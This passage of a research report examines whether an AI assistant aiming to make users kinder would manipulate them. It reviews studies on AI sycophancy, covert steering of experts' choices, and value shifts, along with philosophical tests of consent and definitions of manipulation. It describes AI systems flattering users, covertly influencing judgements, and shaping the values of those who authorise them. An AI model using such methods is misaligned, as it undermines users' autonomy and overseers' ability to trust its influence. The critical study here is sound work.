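These shifts can matter even though they fade quickly, because the values that are prominent while someone decides are the ones that affect the decision. If a user asks an assistant whether to lend money to a brother, and answers the brother before closing the window, a shift that lasts ten minutes is long enough. Fading also makes it harder for the company to measure lasting improvement. A kindness questionnaire given right after each conversation could record an improvement every time, even if each improvement had gone by the next task.

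Judgements in the Hong Kong study stayed changed for two weeks, while value priorities in the US study recovered within one session. One possible reason is that the Hong Kong participants later judged the same acts they had discussed, and could remember the arguments or their own last answer, while the American participants faced a new dilemma and new questions. If so, a conversation changes people's views of its subject for longer than it changes their values in general.

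More lasting change is possible without AI. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites a 2014 study by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv of an exercise designed to increase benevolence by having people convince themselves to care about others. The effects of one 30-minute session were still detectable four weeks later. An AI assistant could presumably lead people through a similar exercise, and could do so openly.

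### Moral verdicts in real conversations

In ordinary use, people often ask AI for moral judgements. *Who's in Charge?* used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper counts a value judgement as distorted when it isn't authentic to the person's own values. Its example is someone who knows that a local forest is ecologically important, but whom an AI pressures, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Changing their mind after the AI corrected a factual mistake would count as genuine learning.

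Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's own values are, so the study couldn't apply this distinction directly to most conversations. It measured the potential for distortion, judged mainly by who was doing the moral reasoning:

- **None:** Claude helps the user work out their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild:** the user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion but keeps the final say.
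- **Moderate:** the user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Severe:** the user systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 such conversations daily.

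In the moderate and severe cases, Claude most often passed judgment on somebody's character. Users described a partner and asked whether the partner was manipulative, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely objected to them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, including distorted beliefs and delegated decisions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. An assistant with the goal of making people kinder would pursue it mostly in conversations about relationships.

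The study found no case in the main sample where a user's value judgement had actually been distorted. It did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Some users sent a message that Claude had written, then regretted it and said the message didn't sound like them.

The zero means very little, however, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation. A user who had fully adopted Claude's values would not see any harm, so the method would miss them. A separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations did include some with signs of distorted value judgements, and these received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers attribute this partly to expressions of regret, one of the signs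 the method looks for.

The measure can also err in the other direction, because someone who asks Claude a moral question may have good reason to trust its answer, just as people trust priests, grandparents and sensible friends. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself, but argues that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering that user, even if the intention is good. This objection applies to an AI with a hidden goal of making people kinder, even if its idea of kindness is correct.

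### How flattery affects quarrels

There is some evidence that ordinary assistants can make people less considerate, which supports developers who worry about their users' characters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how readily 11 leading models of the time took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

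Cheng and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that flattered them by endorsing what they had done, and the others talked to a model that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing how they behaved. In a separate experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts, the differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

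Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better, trusted that model more, and were more willing to use it again, so training on their approval would favour flattery.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a less flattering one, but not with using no AI. So the difference could be because flattery made people less willing to apologise, or because frank replies made them more willing. They also didn't follow participants to see who got in touch with the other person, so we don't know whether willingness to apologise led to actual apologies.

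In a further analysis, the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may explain the difference. If so, an assistant could encourage reconciliation by asking how the other person might see the quarrel. This method is honest and easy for the user to notice.

Developers could act on these findings without adopting an outcome goal. A limit such as "do not tell users they are right when they are not" would address the harm that Cheng and colleagues found. An outcome goal might even lead to another kind of flattery. An assistant that praised every generous remark could leave users so satisfied with their own kindness that they saw no need to apologise.

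### Changing what surrounds people

Software can also affect how people feel about one another without talking to them. In a field experiment that Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, 1,256 users of the social network X agreed to let a browser extension reorder their feeds for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Participants felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale when the extension moved these posts down, and about two points colder when it moved them up.

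The same tool worked in both directions, much like the chatbot in Hong Kong. The participants had consented, but a platform could reorder everyone's feed without asking, and few users would notice. Warmth towards a political party is a feeling about one group, so it could rise or fall without any change in how much a person values tolerance.

Kanwal and Tran treat older research on bots that encourage cooperation as a precedent. In a 2020 experiment by Shirado and Christakis, people in online networks could give up some of their own money to benefit their neighbours. Simple bots intervened in who was connected to whom, and cooperation rose. But the bots had changed people's circumstances, and that alone can explain the result. Someone who always returns a favour will cooperate more when surrounded by generous neighbours, without any change in their values.

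If a company scores cooperation or kindness by behaviour, the score could rise because users had become better people, or because the company had changed their surroundings to make kindness easier. Many people would welcome such surroundings and wouldn't feel that anyone had tampered with their character.

### Whether people notice the influence

Participants in Hong Kong rated the persuading chatbot and the one that talked about pets as about equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion, but these two ratings are weak evidence for that. The study reports no direct question about whether the chatbot had tried to change anyone's mind, and it is unclear what people meant when they called a conversation about pets convincing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants' ratings of the models didn't predict how far their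 values moved, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to influence.

Better evidence comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study Anthropic published in October 2026. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude for about an hour, then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or end a paid advisory programme. Their analysis required four choices of method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight.

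A coin toss decided which option Claude would favour in each case, and participants didn't know that it had been assigned a side. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that Claude had hidden instructions to stay honest and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants chose the option Claude favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that those who had already taken the other side switched in 60% of cases.

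When the researchers later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned Claude. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than Claude's.

The results don't establish Wright's conclusion that the experts passed off Claude's analysis as their own, apparently without realizing it. People who have to explain a choice of method usually give their reason for it, and may see no need to say who suggested it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Six of them guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, although none suspected the coin toss. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

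There are other reasons for caution. The side Claude took had a less certain effect on the final recommendation. It raised the probability of a matching answer by an estimated 17 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Both options were also defensible, so an expert who followed Claude did not make a mistake.

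Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that experts' judgment calls often depend on their values as well as their experience. Still, most people would defer to an AI more readily on a statistical method than on how to treat their brother. The finding most likely to carry over to moral decisions is how people explained their choices. If a kindness assistant persuaded a user to forgive a debt, the user might later sincerely give the assistant's reasons without mentioning it. An interviewer would have trouble telling that user from one who had reached the decision alone.

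### Lasting change and repeated influence

The experiments so far only partly support the fourth step from an improvement goal to manipulation, which was that conversations change what users consider important. People's judgements of particular acts shifted modestly and stayed that way for two weeks. Their priorities among values shifted by up to half a standard deviation, but only until the next task. None of these studies found that an AI had changed someone's values for a month or more.

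There is even less evidence about behaviour, because most of these studies recorded ratings, intentions or questionnaire answers. Claude succeeded in raising donations, but this had no detectable effect on giving months later. Kalla's stealth persuasion, which didn't target morals, barely changed political views.

However, an assistant could make a user act more kindly for years without permanently changing their values. If it is present whenever the user decides how to answer a colleague or whether to help a relative, a brief effect each time could be enough. The user's old habits could return within days if the company closed the service.

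## Whether later approval can justify changing someone's values

Suppose an assistant permanently changes the values of Dana, who was blunt and content to be so. Dana now writes gentle reviews and, a year later, is glad of the change. The developer never asked Dana's permission, but can make the appealing argument that Dana knows better than anyone how Dana's life is going and thinks it is going better. People often come to approve of changes they resisted. Many adults, for example, are glad that their parents made them practise the piano.

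Later approval may not justify changing someone's values, because successful indoctrination also leaves people glad of the change. At the end of Orwell's *1984*, the broken hero loves Big Brother and would presumably say he approves of the regime. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) raises that ending as a worry about his own standard for judging nudges.

Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people approve of good changes more often than of bad ones. By the usual rule for weighing evidence,

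odds that the change was good, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval | good change) / P(approval | bad change).

If nine in ten people approve of their new values after honest discussion, and nine in ten also approve after skilful indoctrination, the ratio of the two approval rates is 1. A person's approval then doesn't change the odds that their values came from honest discussion rather than indoctrination. Any method that works by changing people's standards of judgement will tend to push this ratio towards 1.

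### Alice and Derek

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the approval is sincere. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it for fast food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied. When she first asked for help, she might have found this outcome horrifying.

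If the assistant soothed Alice by leading her to think that her diet was safer than it is, her satisfaction depends on a mistake, and learning the facts might still change her mind. But if it soothed her by making her care less about a long life, she could read every study on heart disease and remain satisfied.

Derek, the reluctant poet, has the opposite problem because he approves of the change beforehand and disapproves of it afterwards. It still isn't obvious that his later judgement should take priority. In the example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, he wants to write even if it won't make him happy, so he accepted that risk in advance.

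Under an endorsement test, a change to someone's values is acceptable if that person approves of it. These tests differ in when the approval must come, what it must cover, and whether it must come from the actual person or an improved version of them.

### Approval beforehand

The simplest test is to ask people whether they approve of a change before it happens, while they still have their old values. This works well for people who already want to change. Sunstein describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started but can't quit. The government puts graphic images of disease on cigarette packets, Ted can't bear to look at them, and he gives up smoking. The images are unpleasant, but they help him do what he already wanted to do.

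There may be many people like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. This suggests that a fair number of people would willingly use an assistant that helps them become more patient, although some who admit to a problem may not want this particular remedy.

A strict rule of advance approval fails when people can't yet see the value of what they would gain. John, the racist in Klincewicz's example, would never ask anyone to make him care about Chinese people. If he came to care after hearing a good argument, hardly anyone would think he had been wronged, but the rule would forbid the change.

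It is also unclear how far in advance the approval should come. If Alice's first request is binding forever, her assistant must still refuse to order her a burger years later, even if her health has recovered and she has thought carefully about it. Asking repeatedly creates a different problem. Suppose an assistant changes Dana slightly every month and asks permission each time. By the sixth month, the Dana who agrees has already been changed five times. The original Dana might have rejected the result, even though every step had advance approval.

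### Approval afterwards

Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein concedes that this phrase leaves open whether people should judge before or after the nudge, and that the answer matters when the nudge changes the preferences they judge by.

He gives the example of Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings made him stop. Now Jonathan can't imagine why anyone would do it. Judging the warnings by his later approval gives the right answer here, whereas requiring his approval beforehand might have blocked them. But the main reason to accept the warnings is that phoning while driving is dangerous, whatever Jonathan thinks of it.

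Without an independent reason of that kind, the test permits too much. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who prefers to remain child-free because it leaves more time for friends, volunteering and other projects. The government nudges this person into adopting. The new parent bonds strongly with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, even though the government pushed someone towards an end they didn't have, knowing that the push would change their ends.

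Pettigrew compares the test to what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. This reasoning is harmless when it gets someone to go for a run, but it can also support very bad decisions. In one example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while if she waits three months there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has, won't wish for a different one, and so will be glad she went ahead, but that is a terrible reason not to wait. Her later approval comes from her attachment to this particular child, and she would have become just as attached to a child conceived three months later.

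Sometimes people would approve of whichever option they were steered towards. In another of Sunstein's examples, Mary's health insurance starts her on a cheap plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and doesn't switch. If it had started her on an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that one too. Thomas, who is seriously ill, accepts his doctor's advice to have an operation, but would also have accepted advice against it. Nobody can tell from their approval which plan or which advice was better.

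In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same gap in decisions that transform a person's life, where people might be happy either way. They think comparing welfare directly may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. The gap is a problem for a developer who wants to improve people, because if one company's assistant made Dana gentler and another's made her more fiercely honest, either company might be able to make her grateful for the change.

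Sunstein replies that the test still rules out some changes. In his example, a worker called Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches until her employer makes salad and fruit easier to reach in the cafeteria. She switches and likes the new food just as much. If she had disliked it, the redesign would have failed the test. The test would also count against Derek's assistant, since Derek ends up averse to being a poet. So the test can detect changes that people regret, but passing it doesn't show that a change was good.

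### Approval at both times

One fix is to require the person's approval both before and after their values change. This protects the child-free person, who objects beforehand, and Derek, who objects afterward. It also protects Alice if her original request counts as an objection to what her assistant later did. It still allows Ted's warning images. Pettigrew considers this fix natural but argues that it fails too.

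One reason to doubt it is that people who disagree with their earlier selves are sometimes right. John would fail the test however good the argument that changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues examine an even stricter rule, which they call unambiguous desirability. Every version of the person that the system could bring about must rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing:

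expected reward(π, θ) ≥ expected reward(inaction, θ), for every reachable θ,

where π is the system's policy and θ is the person's cognitive state, as in the model behind the Bob example. Natural Bob objects to conspiracy theories, so only leaving him alone passes. But the tired Diana also objects to her trainer's nudges, so the trainer must leave her on the couch. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule may often permit nothing except inaction, and suggest that in such cases developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

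Requiring approval both before and after the change can also be too lenient. Suppose a lonely man eagerly joins a religious group because he wants to become more devout. The group deprives him of sleep, isolates him from his family and humiliates him whenever he doubts. A year later he is devout and delighted about it. He approved of this outcome both before and after, but his approval doesn't reveal what the group did to him in between.

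### Approval of the process

Another test is therefore whether the person approves of the method. Pettigrew points out that someone may be glad of a choice but not of the nudge that led to it, because they want to be the author of their own life, mistakes included. He would ask people whether they are glad they were nudged into the choice. For Dana, the question would be "Are you glad that the assistant made you kinder by making you feel guilty?" rather than "Are you glad to be kinder?"

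In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann also judges changes of value by how they come about. In Ammann's account, whether a change is legitimate is separate from whether the new value is good, and depends largely on how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting, and within weeks is obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't. Finley's case is in between,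 because nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn anything either.

This account improves on approval beforehand because Daniel can begin without already valuing jazz, as long as he wants to find out and can give up at any point. A kindness assistant could similarly offer Dana a month of exercises in imagining how colleagues feel, and Dana could stop after a day.

However, directing a process is different from approving of it. Elsa may say that the drugs opened her ears and the pressure was a form of love, because the cult taught her to think so. A test that relies on her opinion of the process therefore fails for the same reason as one that relies on her opinion of jazz. But an outsider can check whether she could leave, and what happened to members who tried, without relying on her opinion. This makes Ammann's criterion harder to corrupt than any form of approval.

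The requirement of self-direction still needs limits, and Ammann presents it as a starting point. Pettigrew notes that people who emigrate tend to take on some of the values of their new country. Many probably do so without choosing to or even noticing, and few would call that illegitimate. Children also direct very little of their upbringing. A strict requirement of self-direction would therefore rule out much ordinary moral development, while a loose one would allow Finley's recommendation system.

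### Approval by an idealized self

The last kind of test uses what the person would say if they were better informed and reasoned better, rather than their actual answer. Pettigrew interprets Thaler and Sunstein's standard this way, so that a nudge is legitimate if the person would agree to it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and computing power, and freedom from irrational ways of thinking. This consent is hypothetical, so nobody has to be asked. The test handles one version of Alice's story well. If her approval depended on a mistake about the risks of her diet, she would withdraw it once she knew the real risks.

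The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the initial aim of a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", act on those wishes where they agreed, and leave options open where they didn't. The proposal gives people's idealized selves authority, but it doesn't give the AI the goal of making actual people more like them.

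Yudkowsky first gives a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A doesn't help him much, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from a deeper reading of what Fred wants.

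Yudkowsky trusts an idealized self less the further it is from the actual person. He distinguishes conclusions that people would accept as soon as someone explained them, those they would accept only after long education and argument, and those they would find incomprehensible. He thinks that humans helping a friend should act only on the first kind, because people are bad at predicting one another's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks they should accept the friend's decision.

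Yudkowsky also wants idealized selves to have more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. By the same reasoning, an AI has reason to leave Dana's values alone if it predicts that a wiser Dana would regret the change, but predicting that a wiser Dana would welcome it isn't enough to justify going ahead.

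Nobody can consult an idealized self. Carroll and colleagues argue that a developer who tried would have to put people into a perfect state of mind, which is impossible, or correct their answers for every bias. Correcting for bias requires a theory of which parts of a person's thinking are biases and which are values, and earlier research has shown that a system can't in general learn this from behaviour.

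The choice of theory can reverse the answer. Pettigrew describes a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Suppose the extra £60 would bring 10 units of happiness if spent now and 15 in retirement, but the worker gives future happiness half weight. Saving the £60 is then worth only 7.5 to the worker, who keeps paying £140. If the theory counts this discounting as irrational and removes it, saving is worth 15 and the idealized worker agrees to a nudge to save more. If the theory counts the discounting as a legitimate preference, the idealized worker refuses.

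Giving an AI the goal of making people kinder makes this worse. A developer who considers bluntness a failure of empathy will imagine an ideal version of Dana who has more empathy and so approves of becoming kinder. The developer then treats their own view of kindness as Dana's considered judgement.

### When the changed people choose the next system

A person's values also affect how they vote and which replies they rate highly, and both affect what developers train later systems to do. An AI system that changes many people's values can therefore change the values of the people who authorize it. If a company asks its users whether the kindness goal should continue, the assistant has already helped form their idea of kindness. If the company trains the next model on their ratings, that model inherits the same idea. Carroll and colleagues warn that regularly relearning people's preferences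 doesn't necessarily solve this, because someone whose preferences a system has locked in may confirm them each time.

A toy calculation shows how much might depend on whether the changes last. Suppose 45% of users support the goal, and each month the assistant permanently wins over 1% of those who don't. After n months, support is

1 − 0.55 × 0.99ⁿ.

Support passes 50% in the tenth month, and the company can then truthfully report that a majority approves. But if 60% of the gain faded each month, roughly as happened with political opinions in the study of 19 models, support would level off just below 46%. No experiment has yet shown an AI changing people's values permanently, so the loop is still hypothetical, though worth guarding against.

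In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines a related weakness in proposals that an AI should follow society's combined values. Such an AI needs rules about whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. People can bias each of these steps, for example by counting only their allies, asking loaded questions, or grouping people the way gerrymandering groups voters.

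People and states that want to influence an AI can also change the society whose values it follows. In Baum's starkest example, someone kills everyone who holds rival values. An AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then serve the killer, and its rules might even have given the killer an incentive. Forced assimilation can have a similar effect by changing people's values. Baum is mostly concerned with such people and states, but the AI or its developer could create the same bias by changing users' values.

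Baum uses "manipulation" more broadly than this report does, to cover any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. That includes teaching ethics, which he thinks is generally good. Separating good influences from bad ones therefore requires a standard, and Baum argues that it can't come from society's combined values, because the influences help determine those values. He warns that without such a standard, developers could use public approval to make a decision look legitimate, as authoritarian governments do with sham elections.

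Coherent extrapolated volition might avoid part of the problem. Baum suggests that an AI that extrapolates people's values may be less exposed to attempts to change the values they actually hold. Someone could still bias the AI in other ways, such as by influencing its designers.

A defender could point out that every democracy has this loop. Schools teach children to value democracy, and the children grow up to vote for governments that fund schools. It would be wrong to call every such vote a sham. But schools have many teachers who disagree with one another, parents can read the textbooks, and pupils hear other views at home. A hidden goal in an assistant with 100 million users would lack these checks.

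### What approval can still show

Later approval is better evidence that a change was good when people are less likely to approve of bad changes. To test Dana's approval, the company could explain exactly what the assistant was trying to do, show Dana the conversations in which it used guilt, and allow some time away from it. Someone with no stake in the assistant, perhaps a colleague who thinks gentle reviews let serious errors through, could then make the best case for bluntness. Suppose that after these steps, 80% of people who had changed through honest discussion still approved, but only 20% of people an assistant had manipulated did. Approval would then multiply the odds that a change was good by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

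Those figures are invented, but corrections given promptly did undo the chatbot's influence in the conspiracy experiments. Values may be harder to restore, because there may be no false claim to correct. The influence still has to be exposed in either case, because people can't judge an influence they haven't noticed.

Someone's later approval can't by itself justify changing their values, even if they still approve after learning how the change was made. A deeply committed cult member may hear a full account of the cult's methods and praise every one. Kanwal and Tran therefore make approval on reflection only one of their requirements for how people's values develop under the influence of AI. They also require the changes to be coherent, based on good evidence, protected against manipulation and empowering for the person.

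For Mary and Thomas, who would have been happy either way, Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people usually pick when they have to choose actively. A developer could do the same by describing the kindness programme plainly to people who have never used it and counting how many sign up. The assistant would at least not have changed these people before they chose.

Disapproval is often more informative than approval. Suppose 98% of people approve after a good change and 90% after a bad one. An approval then multiplies the odds that the change was good by only about 1.09 (0.98 / 0.90), while an objection multiplies the odds that it was bad by 5 (0.10 / 0.02). But people who object are also the most likely to leave. If 300 of 1,000 users quit in annoyance and 630 of the remaining 700 approve, the company's survey will show 90% approval, although only 63% of the original users are known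 to approve.

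## What makes influence manipulative, and whether a good motive excuses it

If people's approval can't settle whether a change in their values was acceptable, the method used to change them might settle it. An assistant that manipulated Dana into kindness seems to have wronged Dana, even if things turned out well. But this report has so far defined manipulation as influence that works by trickery, pressure or bypassing a person's reasoning, which combines three definitions. Philosophers have looked for a single one, and the choice of definition affects what a developer has to prevent. For example, a notice saying "this assistant tries to make you kinder" would make the influence less hidden, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from pressuring people by nagging them.

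### Six accounts of manipulation

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine. A viewer would see a hidden message to drink Coke and buy one without weighing any reasons. Taken literally, this definition excludes most everyday manipulation. The victim of a guilt trip, for example, is usually thinking hard about what to do. A looser definition that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation includes too much, such as dressing up for a job interview or asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toys.

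Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Kalla's stealth chatbot is a clear example, even though it changed few minds. But manipulation can also be open, as when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which may work even on buyers who see through it. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, the burden of preventing it moves to the victim. The definition remains popular, though, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses a version of it for AI.

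Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery. He holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless jealousy. True statements can do this too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who talks you out of flying by telling you about real plane crashes.

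Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. If the influencer's own standards do, a developer who sincerely believes that people should feel terrible about refusing a beggar isn't manipulating them by making them feel terrible. That is a good reason to prefer an objective standard. Nagging is a problem for either version, because someone who gives in to it may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In 2025 Noggle replied that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Sometimes it does, but a person may also sensibly decide that it is worth paying 20 euros to stop the nagging.

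Other philosophers focus on manipulation through pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with him, without being convinced or forced. Pressure of this kind explains nagging and emotional blackmail well, but Iago manipulates Othello without it. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore regard it as only one kind of manipulation.

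Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative if the influencer aims at an effect and didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. His best example is a website owner who lets software test many designs and keep whichever sells most. The winning design may contain a trick, such as a subscription that is exhausting to cancel, even though nobody set out to trick anyone. But the account seems too broad. Someone who hugs a crying friend wants the friend to feel better and isn't trying to reveal reasons, yet hardly anyone would call the hug manipulative.

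Cass Sunstein's 2025 account is more practical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept of manipulation. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, and argues that lawmakers need only an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. They could regulate a company that hides its cancel button, for example, without deciding whether it has anything deep in common with Iago. This approach suits lawmakers better than AI developers, who have to decide how an assistant should behave in millions of conversations that no law would cover.

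### Four ways to ask for a donation

Suppose a user is wondering whether to give 50 euros to a malaria charity, and knows that the kindness assistant is in favour. The assistant could:

- say accurately what the charity does with 50 euros
- tell the true and moving story of a mother who lost a child to malaria
- remark, whenever the user hesitates, that a decent person wouldn't need to think about it
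- send dozens of accurate claims within minutes, too fast for the user to check

Applied to these acts, the six accounts give roughly the following answers to the question "Is this manipulation?"

| Account | Accurate facts | Moving story | Induced guilt | Flood of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Only on the loose version | Only on the loose version | Only on the loose version |
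| Hidden influence | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Trickery | No | If it misleads | If the guilt is undeserved | If it makes the case look stronger than it is |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | If it wears the user down |
| Indifference | Possibly | Possibly | Almost certainly | Very probably |
| Sunstein's legal right | No | Probably not | If severe | Perhaps |

(The last row is a guess, since it depends on where lawmakers would draw the line.)

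Only the indifference account raises any doubt about whether using accurate facts is acceptable. A system trained on a kindness score would choose facts for the same reason it would choose guilt, which is that they raise the score. Klenk suggests checking for indifference by comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. When the system uses accurate facts, the two might be identical, and it would then pass. But it would still tell the truth only as long as that raises the score. That is a serious fault in the system, even if it's odd to call the facts themselves manipulative.

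The disagreement about the story is about emotion. A definition that opposes reason to feeling counts the story as manipulative, even though pity may help the user grasp what a child's death means, which is relevant to the decision. A better test, from the trickery account, is whether the pity fits the facts. It wouldn't if the story made a rare tragedy look common, or if the charity did nothing for families like this one.

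Most people would call the guilt case manipulative. The hidden-influence account implies that it isn't, which counts against the account. But Klenk points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. If the user had promised the charity 50 euros, a reminder might produce deserved guilt. A filter that looked only for guilt-inducing words would therefore flag some fair reminders and miss some manipulation.

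The flood of claims is a harder case because each claim might be a good reason by itself. Dense factual arguments were also persuasive in the experiments. But a user who can't check 40 claims may, without noticing, take their number as a sign that the case is strong. It's unclear whether this counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because the user can see the claims but not how they persuade. An assistant that aimed to reveal reasons would presumably pick the best three and say where to check them.

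### What the accounts mean for a machine

Several of these accounts mention the manipulator's intentions, and it is unclear whether a trained system has any. One could drop intention from the definition, or keep it and conclude that machines never manipulate, or do so only in a looser sense. A more promising approach is to look for a lack of care, either in how the system selects its methods or in how the designer built it. Klenk's account is easy to apply to machines because it can refer to a method's function. Whatever anyone intended, a "watch next video" button would be manipulative because its function is to keep people watching.

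Influence doesn't require intention. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intention out of its definition of AI persuasion. It cites Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had not intended the chatbot to convince him.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion and manipulation as properties of a system's outputs. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to change them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways that probably damage people's decision-making. A reviewer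 can apply these definitions to a transcript without knowing what, if anything, the system intended.

One message can fit both definitions. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming a client's body. They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Someone may use excellent evidence to persuade a parent to cook a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to, in which case the process was sound but the outcome was bad. A guilt trip that produces a useful donation has a good outcome despite a bad process.

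Carroll and colleagues (2023) offer four criteria for manipulation instead of a definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, which is a weaker condition than the influence incentive defined earlier. A system trained on a kindness score has this incentive by design, but so does a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. An incentive alone therefore doesn't make a system manipulative.

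Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The paper argues that people who are aware of the influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. That seems wrong for guilt trips. A user who recognises one, resents it and gives in anyway hasn't been coerced, because refusing was still a reasonable option. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness more cautiously, as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

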